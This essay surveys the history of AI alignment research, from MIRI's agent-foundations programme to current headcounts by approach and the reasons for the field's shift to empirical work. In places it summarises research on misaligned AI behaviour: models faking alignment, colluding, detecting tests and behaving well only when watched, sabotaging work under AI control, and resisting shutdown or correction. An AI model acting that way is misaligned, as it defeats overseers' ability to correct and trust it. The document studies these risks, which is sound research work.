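In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (December 2020), Soares wrote that the project to find new foundations had "largely failed". He meant that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. He didn't know whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. He also said they had been moving too slowly for a field working to a deadline.

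Soares was talking about the programme that began in 2017, though people often read him as saying that MIRI was giving up on agent foundations. That older work continued, and its results that year included Cartesian frames and infra-Bayesianism. Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames are a way to describe agents without assuming a fixed boundary between agent and world. Infra-Bayesianism, developed by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, is a theory of reasoning when the truth may not be among the possibilities a reasoner considers.

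MIRI ended its agent-foundations team four years later. In January, its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, wrote in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024) that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time to prevent human extinction. He said MIRI would now pursue an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, and that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. In its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), MIRI said it still supported various technical programmes. In August, Abram Demski (2024) reported in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that MIRI had eliminated the agent-foundations team and that he had been out of work for a little over a month.

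### Was the field locked in?

Some features of the early years do look like lock-in. A few people supplied most of the ideas. Soares, Yudkowsky and Benya Fallenstein wrote "Corrigibility" with one outside colleague, and Soares credited the same three with the ideas behind the 2017 programme. Soares or Fallenstein was also an author of three of the four papers Open Philanthropy sent out for review. MIRI also hired people who thought alike. Soares said it used to require an "extremely close fit" with its research taste, and for a long time only knew how to use an unusual kind of mathematician. In 2016 just one recently hired staff member had much hands-on experience of machine learning.

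MIRI's spending also kept growing despite the bad review, from $1.65 million in 2015 to slightly over $7.4 million in 2020, though part of the increase came from moving staff during the pandemic. After its 2017 grant, Open Philanthropy gave another $2,652,500 over two years. It had warned in 2016 that it was unlikely to keep renewing its support for more than two or three years without a stronger case for the research. The enthusiastic review of logical induction was part of that case, but most of the new money paid for research that few outsiders could read.

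Even so, "lock-in" doesn't describe most of this. In Arthur's model, newcomers join the crowd even when they agree that the other option has become better, because they value being part of it so highly. MIRI's leaders never agreed that the other option was better. They concluded that progress in deep learning made the danger more urgent, and went looking for a replacement for gradient descent. They may have been wrong, but they were acting on what they believed. When they lost faith in the 2017 programme, they dropped it, even though some staff had to leave because their skills no longer fitted the work.

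The wider field was too small and loosely organised to be locked into one approach. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) lists MIRI at ten full-time equivalents (FTEs). That is probably too high for the earliest years, since the table gives each organisation a single figure for its whole existence, and MIRI listed only three people on its research team in October 2014. The post's model implies about 50 FTEs in technical AI safety in 2015. A commenter who was around then guessed that at most 30 people were doing research on existential risk from AI, and the post's author agreed that 50 was too high.

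If roughly ten of the field's 30 or so researchers were theorists at MIRI, they made up about a third of it. If nobody else did theory and the other 20 all worked on different things, the effective number of approaches was 7.5. If another ten people elsewhere also did theory, it was about 2, regardless of what the remaining ten worked on. Estimates of the early field's concentration therefore depend heavily on who counts as an agent-foundations researcher, and no good count exists.

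People who disliked MIRI's approach soon had alternatives. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a research and outreach organisation, gave grants for AI safety research, many of them to academics. Open Philanthropy, which had worked with the institute on AI risk, also gave it $100,000 for running costs (*Future of Life Institute General Support*). The paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" followed in 2016. That year Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. Like MIRI, his group did theory, including "The Off-Switch Game", but it treated a machine's uncertainty about what humans want as the key to safety.

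Christiano's programme is the most informative alternative because it came from inside the old community. He had written several agent-foundations papers before he began arguing that ordinary machine learning might lead to very capable AI and that people could usefully work on aligning it now. By around 2018 he was developing iterated amplification, a scheme for building capable systems out of many copies of a safer, weaker one. MIRI did not reject him for this. Soares called him a top-tier researcher in the 2018 update, and in 2020 Evan Hubinger, who worked at MIRI, published a survey of eleven proposals for aligning AI built with machine learning.

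### Would it have mattered if MIRI had succeeded?

In 2026 Richard Ngo praised the clear thinking of the community around the early MIRI. Wei Dai, who devised one of the decision theories MIRI built on, replied that MIRI had planned for years to build a self-improving "Friendly AI" with a small team that might have included just one philosopher. Dai thought this plan was a serious strategic error, which is a harsher criticism than over-concentration. He also thought a bigger grant from Open Philanthropy in 2016 would have paid for the attempt.

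Ngo asked for evidence that the plan was still in place in 2016. Dai pointed to MIRI's statements from around 2013 and said he could find no clear retraction of them until much later. He also recalled Jessica Taylor, who worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, telling him that it was recruiting for a serious push towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. He added that by 2016 MIRI was giving up its grander vision in favour of a more limited AI that would carry out one decisive task. This is second-hand evidence, but Ngo seems to have taken it seriously. In *What just happened?* he writes that, as he understands it, MIRI used the difficulty of aligning ordinary machine learning to justify its own attempt to build AGI, and he cites Dai's comment.

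His main reply was that MIRI's plan would fail gracefully. Its first step was to solve agent foundations, and until then nobody would put huge amounts of money and computing power into systems they didn't understand. If the theorists succeeded, they would understand agency far better and could rethink their strategy.

The first step of Ngo's defence fits what happened. The 2017 programme failed and, as far as anyone knows, left no dangerous system behind. But the defence doesn't cover a partial success, in which the theory was good enough to build something powerful but wrong in a way nobody had noticed. MIRI kept most new results private partly because of a related worry, that its insights might help someone build more powerful AI. Even a plan that fails without doing direct harm can take up the time of people who would have been more useful elsewhere. Ngo's defence therefore answers the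 charge of recklessness much better than the charge that the early field worked on the wrong questions.

### What ended the period

Agent foundations lost its central place in the field while MIRI was still hiring for it, so MIRI's later disappointment can't explain the change. In November 2018, two years before Soares wrote that the new programme had largely failed, Anna Salamon, a member of MIRI's board, described the institute as sitting off by itself while many larger and richer organisations talked about AI safety. Soares thought that by then most research motivated by worries about AGI was really aimed at outreach, influence or building up the field.

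Deep learning persuaded only a few of the theorists, including Christiano, to change sides. In 2020 MIRI's research leaders were still pessimistic about most other alignment proposals, and they expected their next projects to differ from the popular ones. They never conceded that the theory had been a mistake. In the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* (2025), an employee giving a personal opinion called the agent-foundations team "a slam dunk at the time". The employee also thought a large research push around 2020 had been the right bet, although it produced essentially nothing.

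Agent foundations probably lost its central place because newcomers, many of them drawn in by deep learning, outnumbered the old field. People who joined from machine learning already knew how to run experiments and had systems to run them on. They did not need to change the theorists' minds. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that the field grew slowly until about 2020 and much faster afterwards, so the early community soon became a small part of it.

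Deep learning also made MIRI expect AGI sooner, so theory that might take decades became much less attractive. Soares mentioned alarm at the speed of machine learning in 2018 and a deadline in 2020, and by 2024 Bourgon thought there wasn't enough time for alignment research of any kind. The release of ChatGPT had also made governments more willing to discuss the danger, which gave MIRI another approach to try. MIRI abandoned the work because it was slow, and that didn't test whether the theory was true.

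### How the early years measure up

Premise 4, that the direction was hard to reverse, does not hold for the early field. Within about three years of the 2014 agenda, well-funded alternatives existed and theory no longer set the direction for everyone else. The premise is closer to true of MIRI, which kept its basic outlook for a decade, but that didn't stop the field from changing direction, because newcomers could work elsewhere.

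Premise 1, that the field was concentrated on agent foundations, is probably true from 2013 until about 2015, when MIRI was the most prominent group doing technical work and had the best-developed agenda, but doubtful from 2016 onwards. A third of 30 people is also a small base for any claim about a field, because three or four people changing jobs would have changed that share considerably.

Premise 2, that the concentration came from more than evidence, has better support. The reasons for doing theory were real, and some still look good. But MIRI selected for people who already found those reasons convincing, most of the arguments came from the same few authors, and outsiders had little chance to correct them. Money and prestige explain much less. MIRI was a small nonprofit, and Soares complained that most people in the field looked at its researchers "kind of funny" when they got excited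 about logical induction. People seem to have ended up there because they liked foundational questions and MIRI wanted people who did.

Premise 3, that valuable questions had too few researchers, is true only in a limited sense, because almost every question had too few when the whole field could fit in one lecture room. To show that the field made a specific mistake, we would have to identify experiments that would have been worth more than another year of theory, which is difficult for the years before about 2015. After that, neural networks were learning to play video games, and researchers could study how such agents went wrong or train them with human feedback, as Christiano and his colleagues at OpenAI soon did in simple simulated worlds. Someone could perhaps have started this work a year or two sooner.

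MIRI's mathematicians were mostly ill-suited to empirical work, and assigning five logicians to train neural networks in 2014 would probably have produced mediocre engineers. If the early field lost anything, it was more likely the people who never joined because alignment looked like a branch of mathematical logic. One researcher later recalled having to persuade three capable newcomers he mentored that they could contribute without advanced mathematics. A MIRI staff member objected to his wider charge that the institute held experiments in contempt, but agreed that it had once put almost all its research effort into that kind of mathematical theory.

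## How researchers are distributed now

In 2025, the year after MIRI eliminated its agent-foundations team, Stephen McAleese estimated how many people worked at each technical AI safety organisation he knew of. His post, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, puts the total at 604 full-time equivalents (FTEs), about twice his estimate for 2022. He assigned each organisation to a single category. Interpretability has 122 FTEs, evaluations 100, the safety of large language models 82, and miscellaneous research, which he describes as mostly empirical, 190. Three agent-foundations groups (Dovetail, CORAL and the one-person Orthogonal) have 8 FTEs between them, and the Alignment Research Center (ARC), his only entry for other theory, has 4.

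On these figures, theory has 12 of 604 FTEs, or 2%. That is probably a little low, because some groups in other categories do a lot of mathematics. McAleese puts Timaeus (8 FTEs) and Simplex (2) under interpretability, and one person at ARIA, a British research-funding agency, under provably safe AI. Including them brings theory to 23 FTEs, or about 4%. Adding Vincent Conitzer's group, which works on game theory, would bring it to 5%.

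Theoretical work has also shifted toward neural networks. Of those 23 FTEs, 14 are at groups that study them (ARC, Timaeus and Simplex) and 8 are in agent foundations.

The number of theorists may not have fallen. In 2015 MIRI had perhaps ten, in a field of about 30 people. Today there are 12 on the narrow definition and 23 on the wider one. Meanwhile the rest of the field grew from about 20 people to nearly 600, so theory's share fell sharply without many theorists having to leave.

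### One approach or seventeen

McAleese uses 17 categories. Their effective number (one divided by the sum of the squared shares) is 5.3, which sounds fairly diverse. But the result depends almost entirely on where the lines go:

| How the 604 FTEs are divided | Effective number of approaches |
|---|---|
| 17 categories, with each miscellaneous organisation as its own approach | 9.9 |
| 17 categories as McAleese has them | 5.3 |
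| Interpretability, evaluations, theory, everything else | 2.3 |
| Theory (wider definition) and everything else | 1.08 |
| Theory (narrow definition) and everything else | 1.04 |

The miscellaneous category holds nearly a third of the field, so treating it as one approach makes the field look more concentrated than it is. It includes Google DeepMind's safety researchers, a Stanford centre and several training programmes, which have little in common. Treating all 15 organisations as different approaches understates the concentration, since some of them surely do similar work.

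Other classifications divide the field differently. Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has one chapter on assessing risk and another on developing trustworthy systems, which it divides into specifying, building and verifying them. A theorem about shutdown and an experiment on shutdown could easily fall under the same heading, so a headcount by these categories might look balanced even if almost nobody worked on theory.

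The split between theory and everything else is the most useful one for comparing the present with the early years, because it is the only one that anybody can even roughly estimate for both periods. If theorists were either a third or two-thirds of the field in 2015, its effective number was 1.8, because the formula gives the same result whichever side is bigger. Today's effective number is 1.04, much closer to the minimum of 1. So by this measure, the field now leans further towards experiments than it once leaned towards theory, even if theorists outnumbered everyone else two to one in the early years.

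That supports premise 1 for the present, but only if all experimental work counts as one approach. Someone who thinks interpretability and evaluations are as different from each other as either is from decision theory will see a field with several well-staffed areas and one very small one.

### Would the empirical branches fail together?

How finely to divide the field depends partly on whether its branches would fail for the same reasons. Evaluations are a good test case. *Evals* (2025), a page of the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, splits them into 12 research agendas, from tests of knowledge about biological weapons to tests of whether a model can copy itself. The page lists 183 papers, and their effective number of agendas is 6.1. But most of these agendas involve watching what a current model does in a test. If models learn to recognise tests and behave well in them, many of the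 results become unreliable together. (Eleven of the papers study almost exactly this, whether models know their own situation and can tell a test from real use.)

Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, looked for shared weaknesses in seven techniques for aligning AI. They start with an example in which ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time and a disaster requires all ten to fail. If the failures are independent, the chance of disaster is one in ten billion. If the safeguards always fail together, the chance is 10%, and nine of them add no protection. Real cases fall in between, and a small shared weakness matters a great deal. If there is a 1% chance of an event that defeats all ten, adding an eleventh safeguard with the same weakness can't bring the risk below 1%.

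They then asked which techniques would be at risk under each of seven conditions:

- Safety costs so much that developers won't pay for it.
- AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly.
- Models start pretending to be aligned early in training.
- AI systems collude with each other.
- Narrow training on something bad, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave much more widely.
- Judging a piece of work turns out to be about as hard as doing it.
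- What a model learns in alignment training carries over to new situations in dangerous ways.

The standard post-training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's outputs and training makes the model produce more of what they like. Dung and Mai think it is at risk under five of the seven conditions, all except high cost and collusion. The same five weaknesses apply to a version in which an AI does the rating, and to weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. Both are also open to collusion, because one AI can be supervising another. All three techniques are cheap and fit easily into how companies already train models, which is partly why they share so many weaknesses.

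Other empirical techniques did better. Representation engineering, which finds the internal activity associated with a concept such as honesty and strengthens or weakens it, has only two of the weaknesses, early deception and dangerous generalisation. Debate, in which two AIs argue in front of a human judge, resists deception but is vulnerable to collusion. Dung and Mai suggest combining the two, since each avoids most of the other's weaknesses. Dangerous generalisation was the most common weakness, and only Scientist AI avoided it. This proposal by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues is for a system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own, and it would probably sacrifice a lot of performance.

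This analysis maps two people's judgments, which they call "highly exploratory", and it is inconsistent in places. For instance, their table marks iterated amplification as not at risk of deception, but their text says it may be prone to it. They also left out evaluations and agent foundations, so their analysis can't show whether theory would fail independently of the other approaches. It does give a reason to treat several popular training methods as nearly one approach, and a reason not to treat all empirical work that way.

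Some assumptions are more basic than any of the seven. AI control researchers, for example, look for ways to get useful work out of a model that may be trying to sabotage that work. They assume that alignment has failed, so their work would keep its value if RLHF didn't produce aligned models. But they develop their methods on today's language models, as RLHF researchers do, and both sets of methods could fail if very capable AI worked differently. Researchers on a small theory programme called high-actuation spaces similarly argue that interpretability tools depend on AI continuing to compute in the same way (at present, through linear algebra on graphics chips) and may not transfer to AI built on something else.

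Control, RLHF and debate are separate empirical approaches if the worry is that models will deceive their trainers. But they are close to a single approach, with most of the field's researchers working on it, if the worry is that the next kind of AI won't resemble a language model.

### A second count, by research agenda

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) sorts the field by research goal, regardless of employer. It covers about 70 agendas and gives rough ranges of full-time equivalents (FTEs) for most. Reverse-engineering neural networks has 100 to 200 FTEs, and tests of capabilities have more than 100. Sparse coding, which breaks a network's internal activity into interpretable parts, has 50 to 100, although it has since lost some popularity. Control has 5 to 50. Tiling agents, the study of how an AI could modify itself without losing its goals, has 1 to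 10.

The biggest entry is iterative alignment, or improving a model's behaviour by repeatedly adjusting it based on its outputs. Arb Research estimates that over 500 FTEs work on this "in some sense". They are largely the post-training teams at AI companies, who make models more useful as well as safer. If all of them count as alignment researchers, and few are already in McAleese's total, including them nearly doubles the size of the field and lowers theory's share to about 1%.

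Arb Research also lists the assumptions behind the view that iterative alignment is enough. Progress has to be fairly smooth, and dangerous capabilities have to be harder to produce than alignment. Models must find it hard to deceive people without practice, and they must learn concepts much like human ones. These assumptions may all turn out to be true, and some of the people working on iterative alignment would readily admit that they need other methods as a backup. But the largest group in the field is working on an approach that depends on several assumptions at once.

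The ranges for theory add up to between 14 and 73 FTEs. The true number is probably nearer the bottom, because the same people appear under several agendas. Abram Demski, for example, is listed under both tiling agents and general agent foundations, which has no estimate of its own. Even if the total were 73 and McAleese had counted everybody else correctly, theory would have 11% of the field and the effective number on the two-way split would be 1.24, well below 1.8. That is about the most favourable result for theory that these figures can reasonably support.

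Headcounts by method don't show which problems people are working on. *Orthodox Problems* (2025), a page of the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, takes 13 core problems from a list by David Dalrymple, a researcher who works on provable safety, and counts the agendas that would help with each one if they succeeded. Twenty-nine address the risk that an AI's goals will carry over wrongly to new situations, 26 the risk that a superintelligent AI could fool the people supervising it, and 24 the difficulty of specifying human values. Six address corrigibility, or making an AI accept correction. One addresses the worry that preventing a catastrophe might itself require dangerous capabilities, and none addresses the worry that it might require plans too complex for people to understand.

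All six agendas labeled as addressing corrigibility come from the review's sections on theory and on systems of many agents. The labels are only the reviewers' best guesses, so this doesn't show that empirical researchers ignore the problem. Palisade's shutdown experiment, which is plainly about corrigibility, appears in the review under attacks on current models and under miscellaneous evaluations, neither of which carries the corrigibility label. Iterative alignment carries no problem labels. The counts also give an agenda with one researcher the same weight as an agenda with a hundred. They are better for spotting problems that almost nobody claims to be working on than for ranking the popular ones.

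### How far to trust the counts

McAleese guessed his figures after looking at team pages, LinkedIn and published work. They are probably least reliable for the big AI companies. He gives Anthropic 40 FTEs, all in interpretability, but Arb Research names 13 safety teams there, only one of them called Interpretability. He gives Google DeepMind 30, but a reader put its safety team at more than 40 people. McAleese told another sceptical reader that he might be underestimating both companies, and that many other staff there may work on safety some of the time. If Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta together had four times as many safety researchers as he thought, the field would have 874 FTEs and theory's share would fall to 1.4%.

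He probably missed some theorists as well. Lists of organisations tend to leave out people who work alone, and his has no row for Demski or John Wentworth. He also puts each organisation in a single category, which hides other theorists. All 50 FTEs at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) count as evaluations, although Arb Research describes a group there that tries to prove theorems about safety methods, with perhaps 5 to 10 FTEs across that agenda. Because there are so few theorists, missing a handful changes theory's share far more than missing a handful of engineers would change theirs.

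Another reader noticed that McAleese's figures for past years keep going up, and suggested that he might be undercounting the present field by 50% to 100%. McAleese said the rise came partly from including more organisations and partly from a change in his method. An undercount would not change theory's share of the field unless the missing people did a different mix of work from those he counted.

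The change in method is a bigger problem for comparing the two periods. Giving each organisation its present size from the year it was founded inflates the early field, so MIRI accounts for only 18% of the FTEs in 2015 rather than about a third. The projection makes theory's decline look smaller than it probably was. It also understates growth. McAleese's fitted curve rises by 21% a year, but going from 300 FTEs in 2022 to 600 in 2025 requires about 26%.

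The shallow review has different weaknesses. Its authors are not specialists in most of what they cover and spent about two hours on each entry. They used only public information, and they say they mostly capture work that is already clear enough to write a paper about. This leaves out confidential research at companies and theorists who are still working out what their question is. The review also contained errors. Someone from AE Studio, a company that does alignment research, pointed out that the company's entry listed three outputs under invented titles. The entry now has the correct titles, but the commenter couldn't tell how many other sections had the same fault.

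Both counts are also about a year old, and neither had a 2026 edition by early October. The review's team has discussed updating it continuously. The number of training places and grants in each topic would give an earlier sign of where people are heading, but neither count includes them. UK AISI has awarded 60 alignment grants in fields from mathematics to cognitive science, which indicates what one funder wants, but not how many people will end up doing theory.

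It is uncertain whether theory makes up 1% or 5% of the field, but the errors would have to be enormous, and nearly all in one direction, for it to make up a large part.

### Who still works on theory

The theorists who remain are working on quite different things. Some continue the study of idealised agents, while others want a mathematical account of the neural networks that companies already build. The main programmes in the two counts are:

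- **General agent foundations:** Alex Altair's group, Dovetail, tries to give exact mathematical definitions of ideas such as agency and optimisation, and runs a fellowship for newcomers.
- **Tiling agents:** Abram Demski, formerly of MIRI, studies when an agent can trust a modified version of itself to keep its goals.
- **The learning-theoretic agenda:** Vanessa Kosoy and a few colleagues want a single theory of agents that covers both humans and AIs and defines what it means for one to be aligned with the other.
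- **Natural abstractions:** John Wentworth, David Lorell and others study how minds form concepts and when one mind's concepts can be translated into another's, which might let people find human values inside an AI's own way of thinking.
- **Corrigibility theory:** Elliott Thornley, Max Harms and others try to prove when a powerful agent would seek power or resist correction, and to design agents that wouldn't.
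- **High-actuation spaces:** Sahil K and colleagues look for ways to infer an AI's goals that don't depend on the kind of machine it runs on.
- **Heuristic explanations:** ARC wants to predict a neural network's behaviour from its structure at least as accurately as by running it many times, so that researchers could find dangerous outputs too rare to turn up in tests.
- **Asymptotic guarantees:** Researchers at UK AISI try to prove that methods such as debate would work if they had enough good data, training time and model capacity.
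- **Singular learning theory:** Timaeus uses this branch of mathematics to detect when new structures form inside a network during training.
- **The geometry of representations:** Simplex studies whether well-trained networks arrange their internal beliefs in simple, predictable shapes.
- **Guaranteed-safe AI:** ARIA and several other groups want AI systems whose outputs come with a quantitative guarantee that they meet a formal safety specification.
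- **Multi-agent theory:** Vincent Conitzer, Caspar Oesterheld and others use game theory to study how groups of AIs would behave towards each other.
- **Brain-like AGI safety:** Steven Byrnes tries to work out how the brain produces human social instincts, in the hope of building something similar into an AI.

Most of these programmes have ten people or fewer, and several depend so heavily on one person that they might end if that person changed jobs. The thirteen programmes also may not be independent of one another. In a passage that Arb Research quotes, Demski recalls a decade in which he and his fellow theorists slowly drifted apart over matters of taste. Then, after one of his talks, he had an excited discussion with Scott Garrabrant, and over the following weeks he began to feel that his usual circle had found common ground.

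## Why so many researchers chose empirical work

The simplest explanation for the move to experiments is that language models made them possible and researchers learned from them. Critics of the field have less flattering explanations: hard problems drive people away, AI companies pay for research that improves their products, and newcomers copy their mentors. These explanations could all be true, but only copying mentors would count as herding.

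### Experiments started to work

Paul Christiano made the case for prosaic alignment before there was much to experiment on, because he thought known methods might be enough to build AGI. According to *What just happened?*, Richard Ngo's history of the period, Christiano was arguing with two groups. Some people said nobody could do useful alignment work without knowing more about what powerful AI would look like. Others, especially at MIRI, said it was probably infeasible to align AI built with known methods.

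Christiano also expected AI to improve gradually, over years, instead of leaping to superintelligence. Gradual progress makes experiments more useful, because lessons from one generation of models are more likely to apply to the next if the two are fairly similar. Ngo criticises much of what Christiano did afterwards, but thinks both predictions have proved right.

These were unpopular bets. Ngo remembers that in 2019 Jan Leike told DeepMind's safety team AGI might be about six years away, and that almost nobody at the company agreed except its co-founder Shane Legg. Leike's date was too early, but progress was faster than nearly everyone else had expected. People earn some trust when they make a forecast their colleagues reject and it comes roughly true. But these forecasters were right about how people would build AI, and they could still be wrong about how to align it.

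In 2023, Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that alignment would advance by trial and error, as deep learning had, and complained that many researchers did theory with little connection to real models. He criticized the experimenters almost as harshly, comparing interpretability to trying to secure a nuclear reactor by doing particle physics. He argued that training models on human ratings would stop working once people could no longer judge the models' output, and that companies mostly planned to improvise when that happened. He wanted researchers to think up methods that might still work on superhuman models, then test them on current ones.

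Aschenbrenner's analogy is weakest for what he saw as the real problem. Developers can improve a model by trial and error because they can see whether its scores go up, but if nobody can judge a superhuman model's work, nobody can score it. He proposed building test cases in weaker models that pose the same difficulty, but it takes some theory to decide whether the difficulty is the same. His argument also can't explain which experiments became popular. Interpretability, which he doubted, is the largest specific research area in McAleese's count of the field.

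Transformer's 2026 article *No, alignment isn't solved* gives a better defence. Companies have released a long series of models, each moderately better than the last, so researchers can try a safeguard, see how it fails and fix it for the next model. Leike, who now leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, says, "We can evolve our mitigations and safeguards incrementally with our models". Unlike Aschenbrenner's analogy, this defence rests on something that has happened in alignment itself. But the method works only if people notice the failures, and developers will see nothing to fix in a model that behaves well because it detects that it is being watched. Eliezer Yudkowsky and others also still fear that there won't be enough time to iterate.

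Theorists had no comparable way to find out that they were wrong. Critics of agent foundations argue that if researchers can't say how any experiment would bear on their work, they can go on proving correct theorems about the wrong thing. Defenders can point to a few connections with real systems. One defender cited a result, which they had not yet checked, that training a network on a task resembling Solomonoff induction (an idealised theory of prediction) also makes it better at predicting text. But that result doesn't test whether an AI will accept correction.

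Some researchers would study language models even if they doubted that AGI would come from them. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) is based on interviews with 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. Seven expected the first human-level AI to resemble current language models, while four expected something quite different. Two of the seven said people should focus on language models however likely that outcome was, because nobody can study a kind of AI that doesn't exist yet. This is a sensible reason to run experiments, but it isn't evidence that the results will apply to AGI. Daniel Filan, another of the experts, recalled that many people once expected the first general AI to look like AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, because it was the exciting breakthrough at the time. He wondered whether people were now making the same mistake with language models.

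### Who leaves and who stays

In *The Field of AI Alignment*, John Wentworth attributes the crowding to who drops out. He imagines two new researchers, Alice and Bob, who each get a short grant or a place on a training programme. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to report what it knows even when the evidence people can see is misleading. After a few months she correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere and moves to policy work. Bob works on debate between AIs. He has some small results, feels he is making progress, and gets more funding. Wentworth thinks Bob has done nothing to solve the problem that matters, but that is harder to see than his results.

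A field can shift quickly towards easy problems because people working on hard ones leave at a higher rate, even if nobody copies anyone else or switches from hard problems to easy ones. Suppose 50 people start on hard problems and 50 on easy ones. Each year, half of those on hard problems give up or lose their funding, compared with a tenth of those on easy ones. After three years, about 6 people remain on hard problems and 36 on easy ones. The hard problems' share has fallen from 50% to 15%, and the effective number of approaches from 2 to 1.3.

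Wentworth doesn't think dropouts explain everything, so he adds a third character, Carol, who also looks into latent knowledge and notices that a model could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. She briefly wonders how to solve the problem without trusting the sensors, sees nowhere to start, and turns back to something easier. She might justify this by saying that the easier version is useful progress, or that it will make near-term AIs safe enough to solve the rest. Most often, Wentworth says, she doesn't think about the justification at all, because her friends treat her work as useful.

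He blames recruitment for much of this. Effective altruism clubs at universities brought in many of the field's newcomers, and he thinks typical science and engineering undergraduates lack the technical background to make progress on the hardest problems. He would rather recruit people at about the level of a physics postdoc and have them form a community largely separate from the existing field. A later reviewer of the post said he was wrong about the technical background of people at MATS, a large alignment training programme.

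The same reviewer objected that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting (working on a problem because progress is easy to show) is a correct decision to work where progress is possible. The term comes from a joke about a drunk who loses his keys in a park but looks for them under a streetlight because the light is better there. The drunk knows he lost his keys elsewhere, but alignment researchers don't know where the solutions are, so it is more reasonable for them to search where they can make progress.

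Suppose a man has lost his keys, and there is a 10% chance that they are under the streetlight and a 90% chance that they are in the dark park. If he searches the right place for an hour, he has a 90% chance of finding them under the light but only a 5% chance in the park. His first hour therefore has a 9% chance of success under the light and a 4.5% chance in the park, so he should start under the light. If he finds nothing, a second hour there has only about a 1% chance of success, while an hour in the park has about a 5% chance, so he should move to the park.

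It can be right to start with easy problems but wrong to stay with them. Alignment researchers get no clear sign that it's time to move on, because an experiment on a language model nearly always produces something worth writing up, whether or not it brings anyone closer to aligning a superintelligence. Wentworth believes the field has already worked on the easy problems enough to know that they won't lead to a solution. His opponents think this work keeps producing useful results.

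Leo Gao, an alignment researcher, replied to Wentworth that most work in any field is weak, but that a field can still advance quickly on the rest. He compared alignment with research on making AI more capable. Language experts used to say that neural networks only matched surface patterns and made no progress on real understanding. They had a point about the networks' weaknesses, but the networks still turned out to be a large step forward. Wentworth answered that in alignment the weak work is also the most popular. Gao pointed out that this had been true of capabilities research too, where many academics disliked GPT-2 and few people noticed the early work on how performance improves with scale.

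Wentworth also proposed a test: whether a piece of work will still be relevant once other people have solved the rest of the problem and several things have changed unpredictably. He thinks most work on current models fails it. But he made an exception for interpretability, which he said might plausibly be on track to handle the core problems if the field had about ten times as long as it seems to have. This is a big exception, so he objects to a smaller part of the field than his title suggests.

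Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel objected more to the tone. He helped organise ILIAD, the theory conference Wentworth cited as a good example, and he agrees that theory is neglected, but he found the blanket dismissal of everything else silly. He thought work on debate was vitally important, and that frightening demonstrations probably influence policy more than long conceptual essays. He also worried that insulting the mainstream would make it harder to win support for theory. He quoted a colleague who said theorists need to make their ideas work in a concrete experiment or model, partly to persuade others and partly to avoid fooling themselves.

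One theorist replied that, whatever the value of mainstream work, it already has plenty of people, and another researcher would add more to theory. This argument is about neglectedness and doesn't depend on Wentworth's claim that most of the field is wasting its time. Empirical researchers would only have to accept that the next recruit might do more good elsewhere.

Nobody in these exchanges had figures on who leaves the field. One commenter said researchers used to admit openly that the real problems were too hard and that they needed to eat and have friends. Another said that nearly all the alignment researchers they knew were trying to solve the main problem, and that about nine in ten were doing work that looked useful for it. The story of Alice and Bob is a plausible account of turnover, and funders and training programmes probably have records that could be used to test it.

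### Research that companies will pay for

Ngo, who worked on safety at DeepMind and later joined OpenAI, argues in *What just happened?* (August 2026) that the work became what he calls "pragmatic alignment". In his account, people justified almost any project by predicting that it would make AI turn out better, and hardly anyone in the community was willing to say when those predictions were self-serving.

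OpenAI researchers first tried training on human ratings (RLHF) in toy environments, which they saw as a step towards supervising AIs more capable than themselves. They then applied it to language models and eventually produced InstructGPT. Dario Amodei pushed to build larger models, partly on the grounds that people could discuss human values with a strong enough model. By 2021 John Schulman was working on WebGPT, which could browse the internet. Ngo remembers him describing it as alignment research because a model that looks things up might be more honest. ChatGPT inherited much of WebGPT's code. Ngo thinks a far-sighted person who cared only about making AI more capable would have done little of this work differently.

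Geoffrey Irving, who had worked on these projects at OpenAI, moved to DeepMind and persuaded it to take language models seriously. He helped start its first large language model, Gopher, in 2020, and then led work on Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF. DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, later said, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot". Anthropic's first paper described a general-purpose assistant that the company had built to have something to align.

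If Ngo is right, empirical alignment had a huge practical advantage over theory. A company could pay for RLHF researchers and the computers they needed because their work also improved its products, which a proof about corrigibility does not do. This would help explain why the largest group in Arb Research's count consists mostly of post-training teams at AI companies. Wentworth adds a cruder mechanism, in which the head of an AI company meets two safety thinkers and adopts the ideas of the one who gives him an excuse to keep racing.

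Ngo's account is useful partly because he includes himself in the criticism, saying that prestige and closeness to power were a large part of why he joined OpenAI. But he often infers other people's motives from what they did, and some of his facts are disputed. After seeing new evidence, he withdrew a claim that Amodei was unwilling to hold back an important paper on scaling. Christiano denies having supported scaling up GPT-2. He also argues that ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had trained it on examples of good conversations instead of using RLHF. Ngo replies that people hired to rate answers preferred a small InstructGPT model to a much larger model trained without RLHF. Another researcher, Beth Barnes, suspects that the small model had learned to please those particular raters.

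Company incentives also seem to have begun to matter fairly late. Ngo recalls that DeepMind's technical AGI safety team had trouble recruiting around 2018, because few people at the company took AGI seriously, and that it mostly hired people without conventional machine-learning backgrounds. Joining the team was not an obvious way to gain status. Christiano and Leike had also committed to working on machine learning before chatbots made much money. Incentives therefore do little to explain why empirical alignment began, though they explain its later growth much better.

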